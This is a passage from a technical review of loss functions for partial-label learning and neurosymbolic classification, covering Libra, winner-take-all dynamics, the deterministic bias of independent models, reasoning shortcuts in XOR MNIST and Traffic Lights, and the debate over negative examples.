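The softmax's normalising constant cancels between the two sums, leaving the mean excluded logit minus the mean acceptable logit. The gradient of this difference is constant, so the logits keep growing at the same rate throughout training. In practice they soon became too large for stable computation, and Sag worked only with an added penalty on the squared logits. Sag satisfies a stronger condition than Libra and has its own uniqueness theorem, but its results were inconclusive. It beat Libra on one synthetic test and in one of ten comparisons on real partial-label data, but did worse in the other nine.

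### Overlapping labels

Under disjunctive supervision, an arbitrary winner does harm only when examples have to agree, since any acceptable answer will do for a single example. Suppose the same input occurs twice, once with the label {A, B} and once with {A, C}. Only A satisfies both. If the current probabilities are 0.02 for A and 0.49 each for B and C, the pushes on the logits from the two labels add up as follows.

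| Loss | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log S | +0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Libra | +1.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Both losses move towards A, but −log S does so very slowly because the first label mostly promotes B, the second mostly promotes C, and their effects nearly cancel.

Zombori and colleagues tested this with deliberately bad starts. They first trained a network for 20 steps on the label {B, C}, then for 200 steps on {A, B} and {A, C}. With three possible answers, both losses led to A, though −log S usually took longer. With 10 possible answers, −log S failed to lead to A in 20% of 30 trials, and with 100 it failed in all 10 trials. Libra reliably led to A. One likely reason the number of answers matters is that a network with 100 answers starts each near 0.01, where the push under −log S is tiny. Zombori and colleagues attribute the failures to bad local optima.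 But if the logits could move freely, A would gain on every step, so some runs may have needed more than 200 steps rather than a better starting point.

A larger version of the test had 100 possible answers and ten labels for one input. One answer was acceptable under all ten labels, and ten others were each acceptable under nine. Over 1,000 random starts of a network with one hidden layer, Libra reached an average accuracy of 95.5% and Sag 99.9%, while −log S did extremely poorly. The uniform loss reached 79.7%. That score fits its optimum, which gives the correct, shared answer a probability of 0.10 and each of the ten others 0.09. The gap is so narrow that small errors in training can reverse the order.

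Examples with different inputs affect one another too, because a network gives similar inputs similar predictions. Zombori illustrates this with two portraits and invented probabilities. The candidates are Leonardo (0.1) and Galileo (0.2) for the first portrait, and Leonardo (0.2) and Darwin (0.4) for the second. Winner-take-all training on either portrait alone would choose the wrong man. A Libra step on the first portrait raises its candidates to 0.15 and 0.30, which keeps their ratio at 1 to 2. Because the weights are shared, the step also changes the second portrait's probabilities to 0.25 for Leonardo and 0.35 for Darwin. Each time the network trains on one portrait, Leonardo gains a little on the other, and he eventually has all the probability on both.

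### Photographs with added candidates

Zombori and colleagues tested partial-label learning at scale by adding wrong candidates to data with known labels. They varied how many different wrong candidates could appear with a class and how often each one appeared. On 100,000 synthetic inputs in 100 classes, accuracy fell for most losses as the number of possible wrong candidates grew, and it fell much further when the same candidates recurred often. Libra and the uniform loss were robust to both changes, and Libra was consistently more accurate.

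On CIFAR-10 photographs, by contrast, with an average of 0.5 to 7.1 wrong candidates per picture, −log S did not collapse, and the uniform loss did clearly worse than most of the other losses. On CIFAR-100, more and stronger distractors again lowered accuracy, and Libra was again the most robust. A plausible explanation for the uniform loss's weakness on photographs is that it keeps pulling the network back towards equal probabilities for all candidates, even when the network has learned from other pictures what a horse looks like and can use that to favour "horse".

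### Learning rules for databases

In the disjunctive tests, a network must write a rule that derives a given fact in one database from the tables of another. A rule is acceptable if it derives that fact and derives no facts known to be false. One group of tasks, CMT, comes from a conference-management system and has up to 55 candidate rules per fact. It has an original version and four versions with distortions that make the databases harder to match. The other group, NPD, uses real data from the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, with 34,965 facts and up to 1,000 candidate rules for each. Small transformers wrote the rules token by token. In each cell below, the first figure is the average total probability the model gave to the acceptable rules on test facts, and the second is how often its top rule was acceptable.

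| Loss | CMT, original | CMT, restructured | CMT, denormalised | NPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log S | 0.83 / 83% | 0.32 / 32% | 0.32 / 32% | 0.10 / 10% |
| Risk-consistent | 0.71 / 71% | 0.18 / 18% | 0.25 / 25% | 0.06 / 6% |
| Meritocratic, β = 0.5 | 0.79 / 92% | 0.80 / 86% | 0.85 / 88% | 0.27 / 33% |
| Uniform | 0.69 / 93% | 0.76 / 96% | 0.75 / 91% | 0.35 / 42% |
| Weighted Libra | 0.97 / 99% | 0.93 / 93% | 0.98 / 100% | 0.44 / 44% |

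These results are the strongest evidence for the winner-take-all account, because they come from deep networks on a task where any acceptable answer is good enough. Under −log S, the two figures in each cell agree, which suggests that the models were almost certain of one rule for each fact, whether or not it was acceptable. Under the uniform loss, the top rule was acceptable far more often than the total probability suggests.

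Libra clearly leads by total probability. But when judged by the top rule, which is the one a user would take, it is close to the uniform loss overall and behind it on the restructured task. On NPD, the uniform loss also left a probability of 0.19 on rules that derive false facts, compared with 0.02 for both Libra and −log S.

Comparing the risk-consistent loss with −log S gives a rough idea of how reliable the differences are. The risk-consistent loss weights −log p_i by p_i/S and halves the result. Zombori and colleagues specify that the weights are held constant during each step, which makes its gradient exactly half that of −log S. Yet the two losses' results differ by 0.12 on the original CMT task and by 0.25 on a version with renamed tables. Gaps of that size can evidently arise from the step size, chance or implementation details. Libra's lead over −log S is much larger than these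 gaps on the restructured and denormalised tasks, but not on the original one.

### Faces, birds and other ambiguous labels

Zombori and colleagues ran their last set of tests on five real partial-label datasets. In three of them, Lost, Soccer Player and Yahoo! News, the task is to match faces to names. MSRCv2 contains objects in photographs, and BirdSong contains recordings. The figures are percentage accuracies for a linear model and a three-layer network, averaged over ten splits of the data.

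| Data set | −log S, linear | Libra, linear | −log S, network | Libra, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 61.6 | 69.8 | 53.1 | 59.7 |
| MSRCv2 | 41.3 | 42.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| BirdSong | 70.9 | 65.8 | 69.8 | 72.4 |
| Soccer Player | 53.2 | 55.3 | 52.3 | 52.7 |
| Yahoo! News | 64.7 | 60.1 | 60.1 | 60.4 |

Libra is ahead in eight of the ten comparisons, but the gap is large only on Lost. On MSRCv2 it is about the size of the standard deviation across splits. With the linear model, Libra loses by about five points on both BirdSong and Yahoo! News. These losses are striking because the theorem describes the same linear model, but with one data point instead of many. When thousands of examples share the same weights, an answer's lead may soon reflect what the model has learned from other examples, and then reinforcing the lead helps. Zombori and colleagues give no results for the uniform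 loss on these collections. More broadly, *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms* (2025) lists inconsistent experimental settings among the problems with comparisons in this field.

### Theorems with several proofs

Zombori and Indruck (2025), in *Partial Label Learning for Automated Theorem Proving*, applied the same losses to plCoP, a program that searches for proofs. A theorem usually has many proofs, all equally valid. plCoP alternates between searching for proofs, guided by a neural network, and training the network on the proofs it finds. The baseline trains the network to imitate statistics of the search, while the other methods raise the probability of the proofs themselves. The table shows how many problems each version solved. Results for M2K and MPTP2078, two collections of problems from a library of formal mathematics, are after five rounds. Results for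 RA-2, a collection of 1,000 arithmetic equations, are after ten.

| Training method | M2K | MPTP2078 | RA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,059 | 507 | 408 |
| −log S | 1,136 | 566 | 278 |
| Meritocratic, β = 0.5 | 1,183 | 647 | 505 |
| Uniform | 1,170 | 513 | 485 |
| Libra | 1,205 | 620 | 500 |

On M2K and MPTP2078, the best results came from Libra and the meritocratic loss, which both lie between the extremes of −log S and the uniform loss. But when Zombori and Indruck ran each method five times for three rounds, the results varied too much to rank the methods clearly, though Libra tended to do best and the baseline worst. The five-round figures come from continuing the best of those runs.

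RA-2 is harder to explain by winner-take-all, because its solved problems had on average only 1.05 known proofs under −log S and 1.18 under the uniform loss. With one proof, −log S, the uniform loss and the meritocratic loss are the same function, so the methods should have behaved identically on most of these problems. Zombori and Indruck suggest that the division of probability matters a great deal even when alternatives are rare. Chance may also have contributed, since the count for −log S jumped from 128 to 278 between the eighth and tenth rounds. In a further experiment, they varied the number of proofs available for training and found that this number alone did not predict which loss would work best.

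## The view that independent outputs force certainty

Winner-take-all affects models that can represent an even spread but drift away from it during training. In 2024, van Krieken and colleagues argued that independent models have a more basic problem. For most programs, such a model can give the observed label a probability of 1 only by becoming certain about some of the concepts. More training or a better optimiser can't fix this, because it comes from the form of the model.

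On this view, a label provides little information. A rule such as "the red and green lights are never both on" excludes one combination of concepts and does not rank the others. Training on the rule should therefore remove only that combination and leave any further preference to the data, which a model with independent outputs can't do.

### One light has to be off

Fix a single image of a traffic light, and let p(r) and p(g) be the model's probabilities that the red and the green light are on. An independent model gives the forbidden state, with both lights on, the probability p(r)p(g). Its semantic loss is therefore

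−log(1 − p(r)p(g))

which is zero only if p(r) = 0 or p(g) = 0. To satisfy the rule completely, the model has to be certain that one particular light is off, although the rule gives no reason to pick either.

Someone who knew only the rule might give each of the three allowed states a probability of 1/3. Under this belief, each light is on with probability 1/3. An independent model with the same probabilities for the separate lights multiplies them and gets a different belief about the states:

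| State | Uniform belief | Independent model with p(r) = p(g) = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither light on | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| Only red on | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| Only green on | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| Both on | 0 | 1/9 |

The forbidden state gets a probability of 1/9, for a loss of 0.118, and further training reduces this loss by pushing at least one of the two lights' probabilities towards zero. A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0, so the model only approaches certainty. But for a loss of 0.01, p(r)p(g) already has to be about 0.01, which means that at least one light has a probability of 0.1 or less.

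A joint model has a separate probability for "both on", so it can set that probability to zero and divide the total among the other three states in any proportion.

The possible beliefs about the four states form a tetrahedron, with one corner for each state. The beliefs that obey the rule form the triangular face opposite the corner "both on". A joint model can represent every belief in this triangle. An independent model can represent only those on two of the triangle's edges, the one from "neither" to "only red" and the one from "neither" to "only green". It therefore can't represent the uniform belief, which lies in the middle of the triangle, or an even split between "only red" and "only green", which lies on the third edge.

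### Implicants

Van Krieken and colleagues extend the result from traffic lights to any rule by using implicants, a notion from logic. An implicant of a rule is an assignment of values to some of the concepts that guarantees the rule, whatever values the other concepts take. "Red is off" is an implicant of the traffic-light rule because the rule then holds whether green is on or off. The cover of an implicant is the set of all complete combinations that agree with it, so the cover of "red is off" contains "neither" and "only green".

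The rule has five implicants: "red is off", "green is off", and the three that fix both lights in an allowed state. The first two are *prime*, meaning that dropping any part of them would lose the guarantee.

The theorem applies to a fixed input, a rule that at least one combination of concept values satisfies, and an independent model with yes-or-no concepts. Under these conditions, the semantic loss is zero if and only if the concepts the model is certain about, with the values it gives them, form an implicant of the rule.

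The proof uses the fact that the model multiplies the concepts' probabilities. If a concept's probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, both of its values have nonzero probability. The model therefore gives nonzero probability to every combination that keeps the certain concepts fixed and lets the others take any value. These combinations are the cover of the certain part. The loss is zero exactly when they all satisfy the rule, which is what it means for the certain part to be an implicant.

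The number of concepts the model must predict with certainty therefore depends on the rule. A loose rule has implicants that fix only a few concepts, so the model can remain uncertain about the rest, but a strict rule may have only implicants that fix every concept, in which case the model must be certain about all of them.

### Separate solutions

The prime implicants also determine the shape of the set of solutions, which contains every setting of the separate probabilities that makes the loss zero. Each prime implicant contributes a point if it leaves no concepts free, a line segment if it leaves one free, and a higher-dimensional box if it leaves more free. The table compares four cases. In the last, the program ignores the second concept and returns the first as the label.

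| Problem and label | Prime implicants | Set of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic Lights, label 1 | Red off; green off | Two segments that meet at "neither" |
| XOR MNIST, label 1 | (0,1); (1,0) | Two isolated points |
| MNIST addition, sum 10 | The nine pairs from (1,9) to (9,1) | Nine isolated points |
| First concept only, label 1 | First concept is 1 | One segment |

In MNIST addition, every solution is isolated because changing one digit always changes the sum. If the model is unsure between two values for the first digit, at least one of them gives the wrong sum, whatever the second digit is. The number of isolated solutions grows exponentially with the length of the numbers, and there are already 99 for two-digit numbers that sum to 100.

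Van Krieken and colleagues prove two results about these shapes, the first of which concerns convexity. A loss is convex if a straight line joining any two points on its graph never falls below the graph. For an independent model, the semantic loss is convex in the separate probabilities exactly when the rule has a single prime implicant. The loss for Traffic Lights is not convex, because the predictions (0, 1) and (1, 0) for p(r) and p(g) both have zero loss but their midpoint (0.5, 0.5) has a loss of 0.288. A rule with a single prime implicant amounts to ordinary supervision of some concepts and no supervision of the others, as in the last row of the table. For a joint model, the loss is always convex in the probabilities of the combinations, because S is a sum of them.

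The second result gives the condition for moving between solutions without raising the loss. It uses a graph with a point for each allowed combination and an edge between two points whenever a single implicant covers both. The solutions form one connected set exactly when this graph is connected. In XOR MNIST the graph has two points and no edge. Any continuous path from (0,1) to (1,0) passes through a place where the two probabilities are equal. S is at most 0.5 there, so the loss is at least 0.69.

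Both results describe the loss as a function of the predicted probabilities. As a function of a network's weights, the loss is generally not convex for joint models either, so these results don't prove that a joint network is easier to train. The disconnected solutions do affect training, however, because a network can move from one to another only by passing through a much higher loss, and gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss.

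### Conditioning on the rule, and fuzzy logic

One objection is that an independent model can represent uncertainty if we condition it on the rule. If p(r) = p(g) = 0.5, each of the four states has a probability of 0.25. When we delete the forbidden state and rescale the rest, each allowed state gets 1/3, which is the uniform belief. With other values of p(r) and p(g), conditioning can produce any belief that gives all three allowed states nonzero probability.

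Van Krieken and colleagues reply that this does not help a model that learns by minimising the semantic loss. The loss applies to the model before conditioning and is 0.288 at p(r) = p(g) = 0.5, so training continues until p(r)p(g) is close to zero. By then the forbidden state has almost no probability, and conditioning changes almost nothing. They also prove that an independent model can match a conditioned distribution only when a single implicant covers every allowed combination that has nonzero probability under the original distribution. For example, if the model is certain that green is on, conditioning leaves only the state "only green", which an independent model can represent.

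Applying the semantic loss to the conditioned distribution would not help either, because that distribution gives the allowed states a total probability of 1 whatever the weights are. The loss is therefore always zero, and the network learns nothing from it. Conditioning also requires knowing which rule applies. This is not a problem when the same rule holds for every input, but in XOR MNIST the rule depends on the label, which the model is supposed to predict.

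The choice of loss also affects whether independent outputs force certainty. Some neurosymbolic systems use fuzzy logic, which replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1 and has several competing definitions of "or". Van Krieken and colleagues examined three of them on the rule "red is off or green is off". The product version and the Gödel version, which takes the larger of the two degrees, have the same minima as the semantic loss. The Łukasiewicz version adds the degrees and caps the sum at 1. Its loss is zero whenever p(r) + p(g) is at most 1, so training can leave each light at 0.5. But it avoids certainty only by allowing violations of the rule, since an independent model with those probabilities still assigns probability 0.25 to the forbidden state, in which both lights are on.

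### A simulation with both kinds of model

Van Krieken and colleagues trained two very small models on the traffic-light rule with gradient descent to see where training would end up. The independent model had two parameters, each passed through a sigmoid, and the joint model had four, passed through a softmax. Every run started with a probability of 0.7 on the forbidden state and lasted 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.1.

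The independent models ended on the two edges of the triangle, as the theorem predicts. The joint models ended in many different parts of the triangle but tended towards its corners, where one state has all the probability. Van Krieken and colleagues conclude that a more expressive model is not enough for calibration, and they experimented with an entropy bonus to counteract this tendency.

Winner-take-all explains the lean. We can calculate what happens to both models from one starting point, in which red is on with probability 0.9 and green with probability 0.78:

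| State | Start | Independent model, 10,000 steps | Joint model, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither light on | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.002 |
| Only red on | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.987 |
| Only green on | 0.08 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Both on | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

The independent model makes it almost certain that green is off but leaves red uncertain. The joint model puts almost all its probability on "only red", because that state had the largest initial probability of the three allowed states. From this starting point, the independent model is the less certain of the two. A joint model avoids near-certainty when the allowed states start with nearly equal probabilities. If they start with 0.11, 0.10 and 0.09, they end with about 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15.

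The independent model's remaining doubt about red is also temporary. Each step with learning rate λ lowers the logit for red by

λ p(r)p(g)(1 − p(r)) / (1 − p(r)p(g))

and the logit for green by the same expression with 1 − p(g) in place of 1 − p(r). The light that is less likely to be on falls faster, which is why green goes first. But red keeps falling as long as the forbidden state has any probability at all. After 100,000 steps its probability is about 0.17, and in the limit both lights are certainly off. The theorem guarantees certainty about at least one light, and gradient descent on this rule slowly adds certainty about the other.

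Independence is therefore not the only cause of deterministic bias, but it does limit the remedies. A different loss might lead a joint model to the uniform belief, but an independent model cannot represent that belief.

### When certainty is a mistake

The 2024 theorem considers one input and one rule, so one could object that other training examples may justify certainty by revealing which allowed combination is true. Faronius and Dos Martires raise a version of this objection, pointing out that the analysis leaves out examples that break the rule. In 2025, van Krieken and colleagues answered with a theorem that covers the whole training set.

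An input's confusion set contains every combination of concepts that its true combination can be sent to by a mapping that yields all the correct labels, including the correct mapping itself. A shortcut-aware model gives some probability to each member of this set and none to anything else. The theorem uses a weak version of this requirement, in which a single mixture of the mappings must account for the predictions on every input. Each mapping must have a positive weight, but the proportions don't matter.

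According to the theorem, an independent model can be shortcut-aware only if every confusion set is the cover of an implicant. This holds even for an idealised network that can compute any function of the input. Every member of a confusion set yields the correct label, so a shortcut-aware model has zero loss. By the earlier result, its certain concepts therefore form an implicant, and the combinations to which it gives nonzero probability are exactly the cover of that implicant. For a shortcut-aware model, those combinations are also the confusion set, so the confusion set is the cover of an implicant.

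In XOR MNIST, a network that classifies each image separately can get every label right with two mappings, the correct one and the one that swaps 0 and 1. A pair of different digits has the confusion set {(0,1), (1,0)}, and a pair of equal digits has {(0,0), (1,1)}. Every implicant fixes both digits, so each cover has only one member, and the condition fails for every input. An independent model cannot express even slight doubt correctly. Suppose the intended probabilities are 0.99 for (0,1) and 0.01 for (1,0). An independent model would set the first digit's probability of being a 1 to 0.01 and the second's to 0.99. This gives (0,1) a probability of 0.9801 and (1,0) only 0.0001. The forbidden pairs, (0,0) and (1,1), get 0.0099 each, about a hundred times as much as (1,0).

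The condition does hold for the program that returns only the first concept. The labels reveal the first concept and give no information about the second, so two mappings remain, the correct one and the one that flips the second concept. If the first concept is 1, the confusion set is {(1,0), (1,1)}, which is the cover of the implicant "the first concept is 1". An independent model can be certain of the first concept and give the second any probability. Van Krieken and colleagues admit that the example looks dull, but they argue that its dullness illustrates the theorem's condition, which requires the training data to determine some concepts completely and leave the others entirely free. They don't regard such programs as meaningful in practice.

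A stricter requirement is that the model can represent *every* mixture of the mappings. An independent model meets this requirement only if each confusion set has one member, or two that differ in a single concept. For example, an independent model can spread its probability evenly over the four combinations of two free concepts, but it cannot give half its probability to (0,0) and half to (1,1).

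A confusion set with one member always satisfies the theorem, because a complete combination that obeys the rule is itself an implicant. This case includes Traffic Lights. Once the training data contain pairs with both lights on, a network that classifies each image separately can identify every digit, and its certainty is justified. Van Krieken and colleagues accept this and report high concept accuracy for an independent model on that task. Independence is therefore harmless in Traffic Lights, the example that introduced the problem in 2024, when the training set is complete. The argument against independence depends on tasks with shortcuts, such as XOR MNIST.

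### Reading images separately

Independent models often classify each image separately, but that is a different choice from multiplying the probabilities. A network could use both images to predict each digit and still multiply the results. Whether it classifies the images separately affects the number of shortcuts, which Marconato and colleagues count for XOR MNIST in their overview of reasoning shortcuts. If the mapping can depend on both digits at once, each of the two pairs with label 0 can map to either of those pairs, and the same is true of the two pairs with label 1. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 mappings that yield correct labels, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If the network must apply the same classifier to each image separately, the only shortcut is swapping 0 and 1.

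For Traffic Lights, the same count gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings for the three allowed states and one for the forbidden state. A network that reads both images together therefore has 26 shortcuts, while one that reads them separately has none. Reading them together also enlarges the confusion set of each allowed state to all three allowed states. No implicant covers exactly these three states, so an independent model that reads both images together cannot be shortcut-aware even on Traffic Lights. Certainty is justified on this task because the network reads the images separately and some examples have both lights on, not because the probabilities are multiplied.

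### Twenty runs on XOR MNIST

The theorem limits what an independent model can represent. Van Krieken and colleagues also tested what such a model learns when a shortcut is available. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, with the semantic loss on XOR MNIST, pairing the images so that each occurred only once. The same network classified both images of a pair, with a single sigmoid output for the probability that the image shows a 1. Each run used the Adam optimiser for five epochs, with a learning rate of 0.0001, batches of 64 and no tuning.

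All 20 runs learned the labels, and 11 of them learned the swapped digits, about what 20 tosses of a fair coin would give. The form of the loss may explain this split. Let a be the network's average probability of answering "1" for images of ones, and b the same for images of zeros. Both are close to 0.5 at the start of training. If the four kinds of pair are equally common, a small training step near that point raises the larger of a and b and lowers the other by the same amount, to a first approximation. The network therefore learns the correct digits if a is slightly larger and the swapped digits if b is. The initial weights and the order of the examples determine which is larger.

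This process resembles winner-take-all, since a small accidental lead grows until it decides the outcome. It differs in that the independent model has no satisfactory place to stop. With the correct uncertainty about each digit, a = b = 0.5, the model could not predict the label.

Marconato and colleagues had already proved in 2023 that any mixture of mappings that yield correct labels is optimal under the likelihood. They also noted the underlying limitation that systems based on the semantic loss cannot express all of these mixtures. The loss from a single training run therefore does not show whether the model has learned the true concepts, a shortcut or a mixture.

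### How far the theorems reach

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) lists the claim that symbolic concepts must be independent as a misconception. It calls independence "a modelling choice, not a general requirement of neurosymbolic AI", and stresses that the theorems apply only where a system imposes it. Some neurosymbolic systems, including those based on Markov logic, represent dependencies between concepts directly. Even DeepProbLog, a programming language whose basic random choices are all independent, can express dependent concepts if the program derives them from a shared cause. In XOR MNIST, for instance, a programmer could add a hidden coin toss that decides whether to swap the network's digits. The digits are then independent given the outcome of the toss, but dependent when averaged over both outcomes.

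Van Krieken and colleagues agree that such languages can in principle represent any distribution. They reply that someone has to add the extra variables to the program, and that researchers who compare systems on shared benchmarks use fixed programs without them. The theorems then apply to several widely used systems, such as DeepProbLog, NeurASP and Scallop. The two positions are compatible because the theorems cover a common way of building neurosymbolic predictors, and a developer who knows about the limitation can build them differently, though this makes computation harder.

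Independence can also fail without any shortcut. Both theorems about shortcut-awareness assume that the input fully determines the concepts. But if a lorry hides part of a junction from a self-driving car, the image may be compatible with several states of the road, and the concepts may depend on one another. Suppose the hidden traffic light is equally likely to be red or green but never both. The correct belief then gives probability one half to red without green and one half to green without red. No independent model can represent this belief, even with perfect supervision of every concept.

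In the opposite case, where the input determines the concepts and the task has no shortcuts, an independent model can represent the truth and the labels are enough to identify it. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat the search for shortcuts as a constraint satisfaction problem. Their algorithm checks in advance whether the constraints allow only the intended mapping of concepts, and they tested it on eight benchmark domains. They also prove that this question is coNP-complete, which means that no known method answers it efficiently for every program, and that counting the shortcuts is harder still. When the algorithm finds a shortcut, a second procedure adds constraints until none is left. In favourable cases, resolving the ambiguity takes a number of extra label queries that grows only logarithmically.

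## The view that missing negative examples are to blame

Faronius and Dos Martires showed in 2025 that independent models can learn the right concepts on Traffic Lights from the labels alone when training includes negative examples, which are pairs that break the rule because both lights are on. They concluded that the false certainty van Krieken and colleagues described in 2024 came from leaving out such examples, not from independence.

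### The semantic loss as disjunctive supervision

Their argument starts with the theorem that neurosymbolic classification is a special case of disjunctive supervision. The proof is mostly a change of notation. Treat each concept combination as an answer, and write the label as a row of bits, with a 1 for each combination that produces it. With the states in the order "neither", "only red", "only green" and "both", label 1 in Traffic Lights becomes (1,1,1,0) and label 0 becomes (0,0,0,1). If b_m is the bit for combination m, the loss is

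−log Σ b_m p_m

which is the loss for disjunctive supervision.

In neurosymbolic classification, an independent model computes each p_m as a product of separate probabilities. The winner-take-all theorem does not apply to such a model, even though the loss is the same, because the theorem assumes a softmax in which every answer has its own logit.

The other restriction is that the rows of bits for different labels never overlap, because the program gives each combination exactly one label. One program therefore can't give the same input overlapping labels such as {A, B} and {A, C}, which together would single out A. Training can resolve an ambiguity only through other inputs that the same network classifies.

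### Three experiments on Traffic Lights

For a problem with two labels, Faronius and Dos Martires write the semantic loss with one term for each label:

label 1: −log P(label 1)

label 0: −log(1 − P(label 1))

They call the loss in the 2024 analysis "truncated" because it has only the first term. To test whether the second term matters, they trained networks on 3,200 pairs of MNIST images and tested them on 200, 50 for each of the four states. Only one state in four breaks the rule, so they oversampled pairs with both lights on. They recorded the test predictions after every training step.

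The first experiment used a single network that read both images and had a softmax over four outputs. The second used two networks, one for each light, and multiplied their probabilities. The third repeated the second without the term for label 0.

| Model | Labels used | Answer on pairs that obey the rule | Answer on pairs with both lights on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One softmax over four states | 1 and 0 | The same allowed output, whatever the digits | "Both on" |
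| Two independent networks | 1 and 0 | The true state | "Both on" |
| Two independent networks | 1 only | "Both off" | "Both off" |

The first result, averaged over 20 runs, is winner-take-all. The three allowed outputs are interchangeable because permuting them doesn't change the probability of any label, and a network that always outputs the same one can have zero loss.

The second result agrees with van Krieken and colleagues' 2024 theorem, even though it seems to contradict their work, because these networks became nearly certain about every concept. The networks' certainty was correct, so it is not deterministic bias in the narrow sense.

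Faronius, Zuidberg dos Martires and De Raedt gave an earlier version of this diagnosis in *Independence is not the issue*, a 2025 conference poster. They blamed "determinism" and tested a model that predicts the green light conditionally on the red one. This dependent model also became overconfident when the rule was never violated. An independent model did not become overconfident when they made the rule false in 60% of cases. The poster gives no numerical scores, but its results support the claim that allowing dependence between the lights does not prevent overconfidence.

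### How two ones teach the network a zero

van Krieken and colleagues explained in their 2025 reply why the second experiment works. A pair with label 0 must consist of two ones. Let p(r) and p(g) again be the predicted probabilities that the red and green lights are on. The loss for such a pair is

−log(p(r)p(g)) = −log p(r) − log p(g)

This is the ordinary negative log-likelihood for two images labelled "1", so the negative examples give the network full supervision on what a 1 looks like.

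A mixed pair has label 1 and a loss of −log(1 − p(r)p(g)). Suppose the red image is a 1 and the green image is a 0. Once the network recognises the 1, p(r) is close to 1 and the loss is close to −log(1 − p(g)), the ordinary loss for an image labelled "0".

We can follow this change in the gradient. The table shows how one mixed pair moves the logits for "on" with a step size of 1. We hold the probability that the 0 is a 1 at 0.5 throughout.

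| Probability that the 1 is a 1 | Push on the logit of the 1 | Push on the logit of the 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| 0.90 | −0.08 | −0.41 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.49 |

At first the mixed pair lowers both logits equally, although only the 0's logit should fall. As the network learns from the negative examples to recognise ones, the pair comes to lower almost only the 0's logit.

Mixed pairs are necessary when each light has its own network. If the training set contained only pairs of ones and pairs of zeros, one network could keep classifying zeros as ones, because the product p(r)p(g) would still be zero on every pair of zeros as long as the other network classified them correctly. The red network therefore needs pairs in which only the green light is on, and the green network needs pairs in which only the red light is on.

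The same gradient explains why the networks in the third experiment predicted "both off". Without the term for label 0, every pair that contributes to training has the loss −log(1 − p(r)p(g)), and minimizing it lowers both logits whatever the images show. Since no example raises a logit, nothing trains the networks to recognize a 1.

### Was the loss truncated?

In *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) define the semantic loss for a single constraint as the negative logarithm of the probability of satisfying it, up to a constant factor. They include no term for examples that violate the constraint. Their definition therefore does not support Faronius and Dos Martires's statement that the loss as first derived covers both positive and negative examples.

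The second term appears when developers use the loss for classification, and it is also a semantic loss. Since 1 − P(label 1) equals P(label 0), the term for a negative example is the semantic loss for the rule "both lights are on". Each example contributes one term, for the rule that matches its label. The 2024 paper by van Krieken and colleagues allows the rule to vary between examples, and describes MNIST addition as a task in which the constraint changes with the observed sum. The objection is still right about the data, because the paper's traffic-light analysis fixes one input and can't show what a network would learn from others.

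Whether negative examples exist depends on how the rule is used. In the 2024 example, a network predicts that a traffic light is red and green at once, and the rule corrects the prediction. If the rule is true, this never happens, so nobody can photograph a violation. Faronius and Dos Martires changed the task to predicting whether a pair of images obeys the rule, which requires pairs that obey it and pairs that violate it. Logical rules are used in both ways in practice, but the remedy Faronius and Dos Martires propose is available only when the task is to predict whether the rule is obeyed.

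They also object that the 2024 analysis does not apply to semi-supervised learning, where the semantic loss only supplements an ordinary supervised loss. Xu and colleagues used it this way on MNIST, keeping the labels of only 100 training images and applying the rule "exactly one class is true" to the unlabelled ones. Every image obeys this rule, so there are no negative examples. Accuracy was 98.4%, compared with 78.5% for the same kind of network without the semantic loss.

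Xu and colleagues deliberately push the network to assign a class confidently even to unlabelled images, and the 100 labelled images indicate which class is which. The semantic loss favours certainty on each unlabelled image, as the 2024 theorem implies, although the objection is right that the rule doesn't have to identify the digits by itself. With two classes, a prediction of 0.5 for each has a semantic loss of 0.69, while certainty about either has a loss of 0. Favouring certainty helps with clear digits but harms calibration on ambiguous images.

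### The reply from XOR MNIST

van Krieken and colleagues replied that the Traffic Lights experiments are "confounded" because the task has no reasoning shortcut for independent models that read each image separately. XOR MNIST has one, and 11 of their 20 independent models learned it even though the training set contains plenty of examples of both labels.

They compared independent, joint and autoregressive models on both tasks. The autoregressive model predicts the first digit and then the second given the first, so its digits can depend on each other. The table gives the results for the semantic loss, averaged over 20 runs. Every model predicted at least 99.7% of the labels correctly on average.

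| Model | Traffic Lights: concept accuracy | Traffic Lights: concept ECE | XOR MNIST: concept accuracy | XOR MNIST: concept ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99.9% | 0.2% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Joint | 69.3% | 29.7% | 53.6% | 45.0% |
| Autoregressive | 99.9% | 0.1% | 45.0% | 55.0% |

The independent model's success on Traffic Lights confirms the second experiment of Faronius and Dos Martires, this time with one network for both images. The joint model's average score of 69.3% is consistent with their first experiment. If zeros and ones were equally common, a model that recognised pairs of ones and answered "both off" for everything else would get 75% of the digits right, and one that answered "only red on" instead would get 62.5%. The joint model's score is between the two.

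The autoregressive model recovered the digits as well as the independent one, though it does not assume independence. Faronius and Dos Martires credit independence with preventing winner-take-all, but their Traffic Lights experiments could not isolate its effect, because the two models they compared differ in two ways. The independent one multiplies its probabilities and also reads each image separately.

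Its design probably explains why. It uses the same classifier for both digits, and when it predicts the second digit, it receives only a one-number summary of the first image, along with the first digit. Van Krieken and colleagues also tried versions that joined the two images. On Traffic Lights, those versions became overconfident in a single allowed combination, as the joint model did. Restricting how the network combines the images appears to matter more here than multiplying the probabilities.

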